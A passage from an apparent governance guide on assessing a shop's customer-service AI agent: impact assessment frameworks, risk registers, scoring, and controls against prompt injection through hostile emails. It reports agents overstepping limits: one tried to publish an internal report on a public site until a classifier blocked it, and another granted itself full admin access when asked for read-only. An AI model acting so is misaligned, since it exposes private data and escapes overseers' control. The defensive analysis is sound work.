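| Incoming email | A tenant whose landlord writes to the shop | The agent stores the tenant's illness, which the landlord mentioned |
| Retrieved files | Relatives and neighbours named in old support cases | Their details appear in a stranger's answer |
| Outgoing messages | The new occupant of a customer's old address | They get a visit from a courier collecting a heater they never had |
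| Memory | People who write months after the agent saved an error | The agent treats them according to a false note |

Memory is the hardest row to fill in, because the people it affects may have had no contact with the organisation when the error began. For example, the office assistant that a manager used to sort job applications might save a note that a gap in someone's work history means they were dismissed. The note came from one application, but it could count against every later applicant who took time off to care for a parent.

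Some affected people don't appear on the map. If the shop closes its phone line because the agent handles most questions, customers who can't use email lose their only way to get help. The assessor should also ask what the organisation will stop doing once the agent works.

The definition of an interested party in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 includes anyone who believes a decision affects them. This is sensible, since a customer who wrongly thinks an AI refused their refund still needs an explanation. But a long list of interested parties soon becomes unmanageable, so the assessor can merge groups that face the same harm and need the same remedy. The assessor can also split a group if some members would suffer much more than others. For example, households with no other heating should probably be separated from other customers.

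### Describing benefits and harms

The assessor should describe harms as specifically as threats, writing "a customer's former partner learns her new address" and not just "privacy". The assessor should also compare each harm with what happens now, because clerks answering the mail make mistakes too.

Comparing averages can hide harm to one group. Suppose customers send 1,000 safety questions a year, and clerks answered 2% of them wrongly in every group. The agent gets 1% wrong, which cuts the number of errors from 20 to 10. But if eight of those ten errors affect customers who write in a second language, and these customers send only 100 of the questions, their error rate has risen from 2% to 8%, while everyone else's has fallen to about 0.2%. The assessor should therefore record benefits and harms for each group separately.

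Harm can also occur when somebody uses the agent's output to make a decision. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a company developing a tool to recognise the dialects of asylum seekers. The company's representative saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the evidence might influence the decision. An independent expert explained that if such a tool fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. The assessor therefore has to identify the decisions people make with each output.

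A checklist of rights helps people notice harms outside their own field. One expert told FRA about a simplified assessment with questions on 50 fundamental rights. The assessor first describes the system and its setting, then drops the rights that aren't relevant, which keeps the work manageable.

### Judging severity, numbers, duration and reversibility

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has published a method called HUDERIA for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the severity of an impact into scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility. It leaves the thresholds to the user. The shop could use these:

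| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Annoyance | Lost money or time, or distress | Serious effect on health, work, home or privacy | Death, lasting injury or loss of liberty |
| People affected | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 999 | 1,000 to 99,999 | 100,000 or more |
| Duration | Days | Months | Years | Lifelong |
| Reversibility | The shop can put it right unprompted | The person has to complain first | Only partly reversible | Irreversible |

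The four ratings should stay separate, because an average would hide the worst harms. A fatal fire in one home scores 4, 1, 4 and 4, which averages 3.25. A privacy breach that affects 100,000 people for years and is only partly reversible scores 3, 4, 3 and 3. It has the same average but calls for a different decision. Any harm rated 4 for seriousness or reversibility should go to senior management, however few people it affects.

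The Council of Europe also recommends considering both grave harms to a few people and milder harms to many. Its example of a small deployment is a chatbot at a local charity with 60 employees that tells survivors of domestic violence about their legal rights and available shelters, and its example of a very large one is an identity system covering more than 50 million people. A wrong answer from the chatbot could put someone in danger, and a scale based mostly on the number of people affected would miss that risk.

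A count of the people affected can also hide how heavily a harm falls on one group. HUDERIA uses "level of exposure" for the proportion of a group that suffers the harm. If 500 of the shop's 40,000 customers get vague answers, 1.25% of customers are affected. But if all 500 belong to a group of 2,000 who write in a second language, a quarter of that group is affected. The assessor should record both percentages.

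The duration and reversibility of a harm depend on the affected person's circumstances, not on the fault. The shop could fix an address leak in a minute, but a person who has to move home because of it could need months. People also differ in how easily they recover. A late refund of €600 is a nuisance for one customer, but another might have to borrow at high interest. These ratings exclude likelihood, which the organisation adds when it scores the risk.

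### Consulting people who do not know they are affected

An organisation can't simply invite affected people to comment if they have never heard of the system. FRA spoke to six parents about AI that assesses how well children read, and only one knew that such systems existed. After hearing about them, the parents raised specific concerns, including how the AI would assess children with a regional dialect or a stutter. Six parents are too few to represent all parents, but the discussions suggest that people can comment usefully soon after someone explains a system to them.

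The quickest option is usually to ask representatives, such as a tenants' association, a disability organisation or a women's refuge. They have seen many cases and can speak for people it would be unsafe to contact. Staff at a refuge might point out that a delivery date can be as dangerous as an address, because it shows when someone will be at home. But representatives know their own members best, and some affected groups have no organisation. Small charities may get more requests than they can answer, so the shop should pay for their time.

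A standing panel of perhaps a dozen customers can learn how the agent works and notice when it changes. But over time, the panel's members may start to think like insiders. A panel also tends to attract people who have free time and write the local language well, and it won't include people whose only connection to the agent is that their name appears in a file it reads.

Complaints are easy to study and concern real events, but people who don't realise that something went wrong won't complain. Suppose the agent gives 200 customers wrong advice, one in ten notices, and one in five of those complains. The shop will receive about four complaints. It should expect fewer than one from a minority group of 40 customers treated the same way. When people don't know that a tool is being used, they can hardly complain about it, so an absence of complaints is no evidence that it works well. Two organisations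 using a tool that searches for information on asylum seekers' home countries told FRA that applicants don't know about the tool. One added that an appeal therefore can't address the use of AI, only whether relevant sources were missed.

Interviews give the most detail about how a harm would affect someone's life. A random sample of 20 people from a group would have an 88% chance of including at least one with a problem that affects 10% of the group (1 − 0.9²⁰), but the people who agree to an interview are not a random sample. Interviews are also expensive and can distress people who have been harmed. They are a poor way to reach strangers named in old files, because the organisation would have to use their private details to contact them.

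The shop could reasonably start by asking representatives to correct the list of affected parties, then interview some of the people who face the gravest harms, and study complaints after launch. Each message from the agent should also include a notice that an AI wrote it and instructions for reaching a person, so that recipients who did not know they were dealing with an agent have a chance to object.

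HUDERIA's users first identify who may be affected, with particular attention to people who are at disproportionate risk, especially vulnerable, or least able to influence the system. They then examine their own team's backgrounds to find missing viewpoints before setting objectives and choosing a consultation method. The Council of Europe's April 2026 edition still listed the detailed questions and examples for consultation as future work. Whatever method the shop uses, it should record whom it asked, what they said, and what it changed or why it made no change, so that a later reviewer can tell a real consultation from a meeting where the shop only presented its plans.

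### Recording measures, approving and publishing

The shop can put its findings in an impact record, which joins the four records from the threat model. Here are two of its entries:

| Field | Wrong safety advice | Vague answers |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Customers with a faulty heater, and anyone in the building | Customers who write in a second language |
| Benefit to the same people | Quick answers at night | Quick answers on simple questions |
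| Harm | Fire or injury | Missed deadlines for returns |
| Seriousness, people, duration, reversibility | 4, 1, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Consulted | Fire service; eight customers who had reported faults | Local advice centre; 12 customers |
| Measure | A person answers every safety question | Tests in the five most common languages; an offer to call back |
| Decision | No launch until the measure passes its test | Launch, with a review after three months |

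HUDERIA ranks measures from most to least preferred: avoid the harm, mitigate it, restore the person's situation, and compensate them. The shop avoids most of the harm from wrong safety advice by keeping safety questions away from the agent. Only adding a warning to each reply would mitigate the harm. Restoration and compensation apply once harm has occurred, and neither does much for someone with a permanent injury.

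The approver should come from outside the team that wants the agent and should be able to delay its launch, as when accepting a risk. The shop should then publish a short summary of the groups affected, the main harms, the measures and how to complain. The shop can leave out unfixed weaknesses that would help an attacker, but it should say that it has left something out. An agent that only searches public manuals probably doesn't need a public summary.

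### ISO/IEC 42005, the EU assessment and HUDERIA

From December 2027, the EU will require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which overlaps with both methods. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 27 of the AI Act, which lists what the assessment must contain.

| | ISO/IEC 42005 | Article 27 of the AI Act | HUDERIA |
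|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | Binding on certain deployers | Non-binding guidance |
| Contents | The system, its data and setting; interested parties; benefits and harms; failures and misuse; measures | The process in which the deployer uses the system; period and frequency of use; groups likely to be affected; specific risks of harm; human oversight; measures if harm occurs, including complaints | Risk factors in the system and its setting; effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law; severity and probability; mitigation and remedies |
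| Consultation | Someone liaises with interested parties who can contribute | No duty in the article | Optional, with attention to people at greatest risk |
| Publication | Documents go to interested parties "where appropriate" | Results go to the authority, and a summary to a public database | Findings and action plans, where appropriate |
| After a bad result | The organisation follows its own approval and escalation process | The article states no consequence | The organisation may decide not to develop or deploy the system |

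Article 27 is the only one of the three with legal force, but in some ways it requires the least. A deployer could complete all six parts without speaking to anyone affected, and the article does not prevent it from starting to use the system, whatever the assessment finds. Other laws still apply, so reporting unlawful discrimination does not make it lawful. FRA encourages deployers to involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. It also explains that the public database will not show the summaries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where people may have the most to lose.

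Article 27 is more practical about what happens after a harm, because it requires the deployer to describe its complaint mechanisms and internal governance. Such a description is worth writing even for an organisation like the shop, which has no duty under the article.

Deployers must submit their results on a template from the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide from the software vendor Aona AI, described the AI Office's template as still in development. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on it and for further guidance. In the meantime, public bodies can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, a five-phase guide by ECNL, a non-profit legal centre, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

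HUDERIA is the most useful of the three for deciding whether to use an agent at all. Its "zero questions" cover whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether the system's effects will be fair across groups, and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to control the risks. The Council of Europe treats incompatibility with human rights as a reason to refuse a system, separate from whether its risks outweigh its benefits. Without that separate reason, a small benefit to 100,000 people could appear to justify a grave wrong to ten. However, nearly every step is optional, so an organisation could claim to use HUDERIA while leaving out the difficult parts.

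An organisation could sensibly record the assessment under the ISO/IEC headings, add a complaint procedure that would satisfy Article 27, and answer HUDERIA's zero questions before signing a contract.

### What studies have found

There is little direct evidence on completed AI impact assessments. The largest relevant study, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), examined public summaries of government AI. It compared three releases of the US government's list of its AI uses, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies had to describe the potential impacts of systems they classed as "high-impact", but 102 (44.9%) of the entries for high-impact systems already in use in 2025 left that answer blank.

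The Department of Veterans Affairs left 94 of the 102 blanks, so the figure mostly reflects one department's failure to answer. An agency may also have done a careful assessment and left it out of the inventory. The written answers are more informative. Homeland Security wrote that the impacts of a tool for screening job applicants' résumés "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment", although the tool was already in use. In many entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by citing its AI governance practices without describing them.

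An agency can also avoid these questions by changing a system's classification. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 with their 2025 entries. By 2025, 44 of them (16%) were no longer in the top category, so agencies no longer had to report on their impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. Twenty-eight of these had moved directly to "not high-impact", a change that required no justification, and 18 of those entries gave none. Some of the changes may have been correct, but the public can't tell which.

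FRA's evidence is closer to actual practice. Its researchers held 38 interviews with developers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. None of the developers or users assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Nobody interviewed about education systems mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about police systems mentioned the presumption of innocence. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply, so practice may have improved since. The sample is too small to estimate reliably how common these gaps are.

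The interviews include a few examples of what assessments led to. A user of a reading test realised that it might underrate children who spoke another language at home, and asked the developer to change the texts and let teachers register these pupils. An employer measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new process or policy. Assessments can lead to requests for changes, but the interviews don't show how often that happens or whether the changes help.

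There is even less evidence on older assessments. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that evaluates employee reviews. The form began with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, with no room to explain the answers. It contained little about why the tool might cause harm. One form from 2023 can't represent Canada's current practice, but any organisation can check its own template for the same weakness.

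### Does self-assessment become paperwork?

Critics argue that an organisation has little reason to find serious harm in a system it wants to use. Riehle, in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises FRA's concern as a mixture of knowledge gaps and the potential for minimal compliance. Training and examples can help a team that doesn't know which rights matter, but they won't do much for a team that knows and wants to write as little as possible.

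The US inventories appear to show signs of minimal compliance. When agencies argued that a system presumed to be high-impact was not, they had to explain why. Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among 109 explanations, and all 32 from the Justice Department used the same sentence, which restated the definition. That sentence could be true of all 32 systems, but nobody can check it because it gives no facts about any of them.

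Publication is one reply to this criticism. The researchers could find the blanks, the repeated sentences and the changed classifications only because agencies have to publish their answers. Yet publishing didn't prevent these problems, and the way agencies published made them hard to find. Entries had no lasting identification numbers, so the team had to match them across years by title and description. In 2024, Veterans Affairs named race, sex, age and socioeconomic status as inputs to a model that scores patients' care needs, but in 2025 it left the answers about data blank. Das and colleagues recommend keeping versions of each record, giving a reason for every change of classification, and distinguishing between different kinds of missing answers. The shop could easily adopt all three.

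Another response is independent review. FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside oversight by independent bodies with enough resources and expertise in fundamental rights. The AI Act lets public bodies that protect these rights see an organisation's documents when they need them for their work, but some data protection authorities already struggle with their existing duties. Most agents will therefore never get an official review. A smaller organisation could exchange assessments with another firm or use a reviewer from a different department. The reviewer should check a few important claims against the live system, because reading the form shows only whether it is complete.

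The third reply is to give someone the power to stop the project. Otherwise, the agent can still launch on schedule after a reviewer finds a grave harm. A team that fears a veto may understate the harms, so the reviewer also needs access to the evidence. It helps to agree on the conditions for stopping before the assessment begins. For example, the shop could decide not to launch if a single unreviewed reply could lead to someone's death.

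No study described here compares these remedies, so choosing among them is a matter of judgement. For an agent that can cause grave harm, the power to stop it seems the most important, because publication and review can't protect anyone if the organisation is free to ignore them. For less serious harms, a published summary and a working complaint procedure may be enough.

An organisation can also check whether its assessments have any effect. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers prepared interview questions for municipal staff about a completed rights assessment. The questions covered who else took part, what the staff learned about the system, whether anyone acted afterwards, and whether someone else reviewed the assessment before it was final. The shop could answer the same questions for its last ten assessments. If none of the ten led to a change, the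 shop should have an outsider redo one to check whether the agents really were harmless.

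## Scoring the risks and keeping one register

The threat model lists the ways the agent could fail, and the impact assessment lists the people it could harm. The shop uses both to maintain its risk register, a list of risks with their scores, owners, controls and decisions.

### One threat, two consequences

Suppose a stranger's email leads the agent to send out a customer's address. The shop might lose a few thousand euros in legal fees and sales, but a customer hiding from a violent former partner could be killed. The shop should enter this as one risk with two consequence scores, because the same event causes both harms and the same control, a restricted order lookup, would prevent them.

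The two consequences may not be equally likely, because almost any leak harms the shop in some way but few endanger anyone. The assessor can estimate the chance of a leak once, then estimate separately how often each consequence follows. The share of customers who are in hiding is a poor guide to how often a leak endangers someone, because a person who works to extract a particular customer's address may be the person that customer is avoiding.

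Some risks harm only customers, such as vague answers to second-language speakers, and others harm only the shop, such as a large bill for model use. For these risks, the assessor should write "none found" in the other column instead of leaving it blank.

Each risk needs one owner, a named person who keeps the entry current and checks that the controls are in place. If one manager owned the shop's loss and another owned the customer's harm, each could assume the other was fixing the order lookup.

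### The register's columns

ISO/IEC 42001 requires documented results but doesn't prescribe a register, so an organisation has to derive the columns from the clauses. Besides the risk criteria, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition asks for documents that carry details such as a date, an author or a reference number. NIST, the US standards institute, has matched the standard to its own AI risk framework, which lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. A workable register could look like this:

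| Column | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Number, date, and versions of the agent and the scales | R-07, 2 December, agent version 14, scales version 2 |
| Threat or cause | Source, path and action | Stranger's email, order lookup, reply with another customer's address |
| Owner | One named person | Head of customer service |
| Likelihood | A range over a stated period | 2% to 10% a year |
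| Consequence for the organisation | A range of money, plus any other aims affected | €3,000 to €30,000 |
| Consequence for people | The group and its four impact ratings | A customer in hiding: 4, 1, 4, 4 |
| Result against each limit | One result for the organisation, one for people | Shop: within limit. People: above limit |
| Treatment | Response, controls and deadline | Mitigate: restrict the lookup to the sender's own orders by 15 January |
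| Residual risk | Likelihood and both consequences, scored again | Waiting for the test |
| Decision | Who decided what, and until when | No automatic replies before the test |
| Evidence | Links to the records and tests, and each assessor's own scores | Order system connector record; two score sheets |

A single total for the whole register can hide the worst entries, just as an average of the impact ratings can. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, scored 54 attack techniques against five open-source AI projects, then scored them again as if each project had strengthened a set of controls. The totals fell by 7% to 18%, but the highest score stayed the same in all five projects. The shop should report its highest-scoring entries and how many risks exceed a limit, instead of a total.

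### Separate files, a joint form, or one register

ISO/IEC 42005 allows an organisation to keep its risk and impact assessments in separate files that refer to each other, combine them in one form, or do them separately and record the results of both in one register. Clause 5.3 of the final draft only calls for the organisation to document how it integrates the impact assessment with its risk assessment and with other impact assessments. Annex A gives guidance on use with ISO/IEC 42001, Annex B on use with ISO/IEC 23894 (a guide to AI risk management), and Annex D on alignment with other assessments.

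An impact assessment can't replace the register, because the organisation still has to rank the harms it identifies against its other risks. When NIST compared a draft of ISO/IEC 42005 with its own framework, it listed no counterpart in the draft for choosing measurement methods, prioritising risks or treating them. That seems a little harsh, because the final draft has a clause on measures to address harms.

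StackAware (2025), a consultancy certified under ISO/IEC 42001, does only a risk assessment for effects on the organisation, but does both a risk assessment and an impact assessment for effects on individuals and societies. This keeps harm to people inside the risk process, but two teams could give the same harm different scores. To prevent this, the organisation should score harm to people in the impact assessment and copy that score into the register.

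Separate files let specialists work without interfering with each other, and a privacy officer can keep sensitive interviews out of a widely read document. However, the files can easily become inconsistent. The risk file might list "data leak, accepted" while the impact file lists "address disclosure, do not launch", and the manager who approves the launch may read only the first. A joint form avoids that contradiction and suits a small organisation with few agents, but the person who fills it in usually starts from the organisation's aims and treats the questions about other people as secondary.

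### Can commercial benefit offset harm to outsiders?

Critics of joint scoring worry that it lets an organisation offset somebody else's loss with its own gain. Suppose the shop uses a joint form to rate each consequence from 1 to 5 and averages the ratings. The leaked address gets 1 for the shop and 5 for the customer, so the average is 3, or "medium". If the shop then subtracts a point because the agent saves money, the score falls to 2, although the customer is in as much danger as before.

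Even without a formula, a company can weigh harm to other people against its own needs. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which the certification firm wrote with StackAware, describes how StackAware noted in its impact assessment that AI could eliminate entire categories of jobs, then weighed this against its own small staff and need to work fast. One small company hardly affects employment, so the decision may well have been right. But the people who could lose their jobs gain nothing from StackAware's speed, and a large employer could use the same reasoning to excuse much greater harm.

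The article also shows why the two scores should be kept separate. StackAware transferred some copyright risk by relying on OpenAI's promise to cover certain claims. Such a promise can lower the organisation's score, but it doesn't help an author whose work was copied unless the money reaches them.

It is better to keep one register that gives each risk two scores, one for the organisation and one for people, each with its own limit. A risk must be within both limits, and no benefit to the organisation can raise the limit for people. With separate files, somebody still has to make one decision about the launch. If the files support different decisions, that person will weigh profit against harm informally and may leave no record of it. No study seems to have compared these designs, so this recommendation is based on the arithmetic and on examples like StackAware's.

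The limit for harm to people has to include likelihood as well as severity. Almost any agent could contribute to a death, so a limit on severity alone would block harmless systems too. Senior management might, for example, set the limit at a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death per year. Like the impact scales, the limit should be in place before the assessment begins.

### Likelihood when an attacker can try again

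An attack that works only once in 100 test attempts is still a risk, because anyone can email the shop 100 times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
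| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A better filter therefore helps less against an attacker who can keep trying. Halving the attack's success rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63% to 39%, but over 1,000 attempts the chance is still above 99%. At a 1% success rate, the shop would have to stop the attacker after ten attempts to keep the chance below 10%. This is another reason to limit what one successful attack can do.

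The formula depends on independence, which real attacks often lack. Imagine a test of 100 different hostile emails in which one always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but the result of 100 attempts depends on what the attacker does:

- An attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success.
- An attacker who picks at random again for each attempt has a 63% chance.
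- An attacker who works through the whole list is certain to succeed.

Attackers can also learn from failures. If each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker then finds wording that raises it to 3% for the next 50, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. The true chance can thus be higher or lower than the formula's result. An assessor can use the formula for a first estimate, then ask whether the attacker sees replies, can change the wording and can open new accounts after the shop blocks one.

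Huang and colleagues rate how feasible an attack is from 0 to 3, given the controls they can verify, instead of estimating its probability. They assume that an attacker with the necessary access can try repeatedly. The rating is easier to audit than a probability estimate, but it doesn't include how often attackers try or how they adapt. The shop can use it to decide what to fix, but can't convert a 3 into a chance per year.

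The likelihood in the register is the chance that somebody attacks this agent and succeeds within a year, so a benchmark rate can't be used for it, as with the tool poisoning tests. If the shop puts the chance of a 100-email campaign at 10% to 30% a year, and the 63% figure holds for its own agent, the annual likelihood is about 6% to 19%. The 10% to 30% estimate is largely a guess, so the register should show it separately from the test result.

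Published severity scores don't fill this gap. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) scores threats to Google's protocol for payments by AI agents. It multiplies a threat's score by 0.97 if researchers have demonstrated the threat but nobody has seen it used in practice. One threat scored 7.2, or "high", with this discount and would have scored 7.4 without it. A score like this helps judge severity, but it contains almost no information about how often attacks occur.

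### What a risk matrix can rank

Many organisations place each risk in a grid with likelihood bands on one side and consequence bands on the other. The bands are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them, yet many grids multiply the two band numbers. Wolters Kluwer criticises an example in British aviation guidance, where the resulting scores imply that one combination is twice as risky as another.

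Suppose the shop's likelihood band 2 runs from 1% to 10% a year and band 3 from 10% to 50%, while consequence band 3 covers losses from €10,000 to €100,000:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 11% | €11,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | €1,210 |
| False returns address | 49% | €99,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | €48,510 |
| Leaked invoices | 9% | €95,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 | €8,550 |

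The first two risks get the same score, although one has 40 times the expected loss of the other. Leaked invoices score lowest, yet their expected loss is about seven times that of wrong refunds. The matrix ranks two risks reliably only when one is in a higher band on both axes. If a risk is higher on one axis and equal or lower on the other, the exact figures could reverse the order.

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Tony Cox's 2008 analysis. As eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports, Cox concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Cox also showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. That pattern is common in a register for agents, where minor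 wrong answers happen every week and a large data theft may never happen.

People also introduce errors when they score risks, such as centring bias, the tendency to avoid the highest and lowest categories. SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, lists this among the known faults of risk matrices in its summary of a review of 30 papers that promoted matrices as best practice. A scale can also be too strict to be useful. In one version of Huang and colleagues' scoring rules, all 54 techniques got the highest rating in all five projects, both before and after the improvements. They suggest trying a scale on a few typical systems first, and treating it as too strict if more than about 90% of the ratings fall in the top band for most of those systems.

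Defenders of matrices reply that a workshop can fill one in quickly, and that the discussion is often more useful than the score. Better design can also help. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a matrix with exponential scales and cells that grow with the risk, a design the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used the matrix answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly, but they still got seven wrong, which is a lot for a tool meant for comparing risks.

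### Ranges and expected loss

The main alternative is to estimate amounts. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives examples of illogical rankings and proposes calculating risk from attack trees. The simplest calculation is expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the loss. A single estimate of each is enough to rank the shop's three risks.

The figures are rarely that precise. For the leaked address, the register gives a likelihood of 2% to 10% and a loss of €3,000 to €30,000, so the expected loss is between €60 and €3,000 a year. A range this wide may overlap with the ranges of many other risks, in which case the assessor should say that their order is unknown. The assessor should investigate the cost of a leak first, because the loss varies by a factor of ten and the likelihood by a factor of five, so better information about the loss would narrow the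 range most.

Expected loss has two serious drawbacks. It treats a 1% chance of losing €1 million as equal to a certain loss of €10,000, although only the first might bankrupt the shop. It also needs a price for every harm, and pricing a customer's life would bring back the offsetting that the two limits are meant to prevent. The shop should therefore use expected loss only in the column for the organisation, next to the largest plausible loss. For people, the shop can combine the four impact ratings with a likelihood range. A matrix is still good enough for a first sort, as long as nobody uses it to choose between risks in neighbouring cells.

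### Do different assessors reach the same score?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires comparable results, but agreement between assessors depends heavily on what they have to judge. In Aviv and colleagues' study, eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 threats by answering 21 narrow questions about each one, and the researchers calculated the severity band from the answers. Pairs of raters reached the same band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80, but the sample was small and the 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

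Huang and colleagues had two assessors rate the strength of 15 controls in each of two projects, on a scale from 0 to 3. The assessors gave identical ratings in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. Most disagreements arose where a document described a control but no file or setting showed that it was running. Assessors who insist on live settings and test results will therefore probably agree more often.

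Agreement can be much worse when the scores depend on values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that when three experts rated AI responses about mental health, only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreements were consistent because they held different views of what an AI should do. Averaging their scores would have produced a score that none of them agreed with. The same could happen when a lawyer and a refuge worker score the leaked address.

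High raw agreement can also mislead. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an AI model scored 57 cases twice and gave the same risk level 88% of the time. But its weighted kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.16. Two people who each rated 94 of 100 threats "medium" at random would agree about 89% of the time. An organisation that measures agreement should therefore check how often its assessors use each level.

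Three measures could improve agreement, though the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Anchored scales** describe each level by something an assessor can observe. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), AI judges reached an alpha of 0.53 to 0.71 on categories with explicit wording to look for, such as a dosage, and only 0.19 and 0.31 on two that needed clinical judgement. People may differ from AI judges, but vague labels cause trouble for them too. eight2late cites research in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently even after reading guidelines, so "2% to 10% a year" is safer than "unlikely".
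- **Example cases** show assessors how to apply the scale. Aviv and colleagues' raters scored two before they began. The study had no group without examples, so it can't show how much they helped.
- **Independent scoring before discussion** prevents the first or most senior speaker from influencing everyone else. None of these studies tested it against open discussion, but it costs little and reveals disagreements that a meeting could hide.

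The shop should keep each person's original score as well as the agreed one. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel that rated products from 1 to 10 but didn't keep the individual scores, so nobody could calculate how closely its members agreed. It also warns of the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating. If the scores for the shop and for other people nearly always match, the assessors may be basing both on a single judgement.

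When two scores differ by more than one band, the assessors should first find out why. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the order system blocks access to other customers' records, someone can test it. If they disagree about how much a harm matters, they should record both scores and their reasons in the register, and the person with authority over the limit for people should decide.

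Perfectly consistent scoring isn't a realistic goal. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), a study of the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities, 85% of the evaluators found the scoring inconsistent, yet 80% still found it useful. A team with two assessors can roughly check its own consistency by having both score the same ten threats once a year. If assessors disagree on whether a risk is above a limit, the team should treat it as above the limit until it has better evidence.

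## Choosing controls, testing them and accepting what risk remains

When a risk in the register is above a limit, the organisation has to choose a control for it. Controls differ most in how far they depend on the model behaving well. A restriction enforced by code outside the model still holds when the model follows an attacker's instructions, so the assessor should look for such restrictions first.

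### Seven choices, from least to most reliance on the model

| Choice | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use an agent | Every harm the agent could do | The time the agent would have saved | Staff use an unapproved agent instead |
| Remove a capability | Misuse of that capability | Some tasks go back to staff | Another tool can have the same effect |
| Narrow the access | Harm to anything outside the limit | Set-up work, and some refused requests that were genuine | The limit is wrong, or someone widens it later |
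| Separate untrusted data from decisions | Outsiders' text choosing the agent's actions | Flexibility | A false value passes through a permitted field |
| Require approval | Harmful actions that the reviewer notices | Staff time and delay | The reviewer approves out of habit |
| Filter inputs | Attacks that the filter recognises | False alarms | The attacker finds new wording |
| Monitor | Repetition and spread of a harm | Staff time, storage and some privacy | The alarm comes after an irreversible action |

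The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before giving them to an agent. If half of the heater shop's emails are questions about where a parcel is, a tracking page would answer them without a model.

Removing a tool prevents an unwanted effect only if no other tool can produce it, so the assessor should list every route to that effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier, a second model that checks actions before they run, blocked the attempt.

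Narrowing access follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The agent must not choose that access itself. In another case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a useful test for how strong a control must be. The assessor identifies the most consequential action the agent can complete before a person or another system makes an independent decision. If that action must never happen automatically, a model that advises on risky actions cannot be the only protection. If the action is a payment, for example, code at the payment system has to refuse it.

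The shop needs a way to intervene when monitoring finds a problem. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations, so the shop should practise both.

### Two rules for dangerous combinations

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Some combinations of connectors are dangerous because they create these same three conditions. Willison distrusts filters as a solution because an attacker can keep trying.

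Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. The last property is broader than Willison's, which covers only data theft. If an outsider tricks an agent into deleting orders, the agent breaks Meta's rule even if no information leaves the shop.

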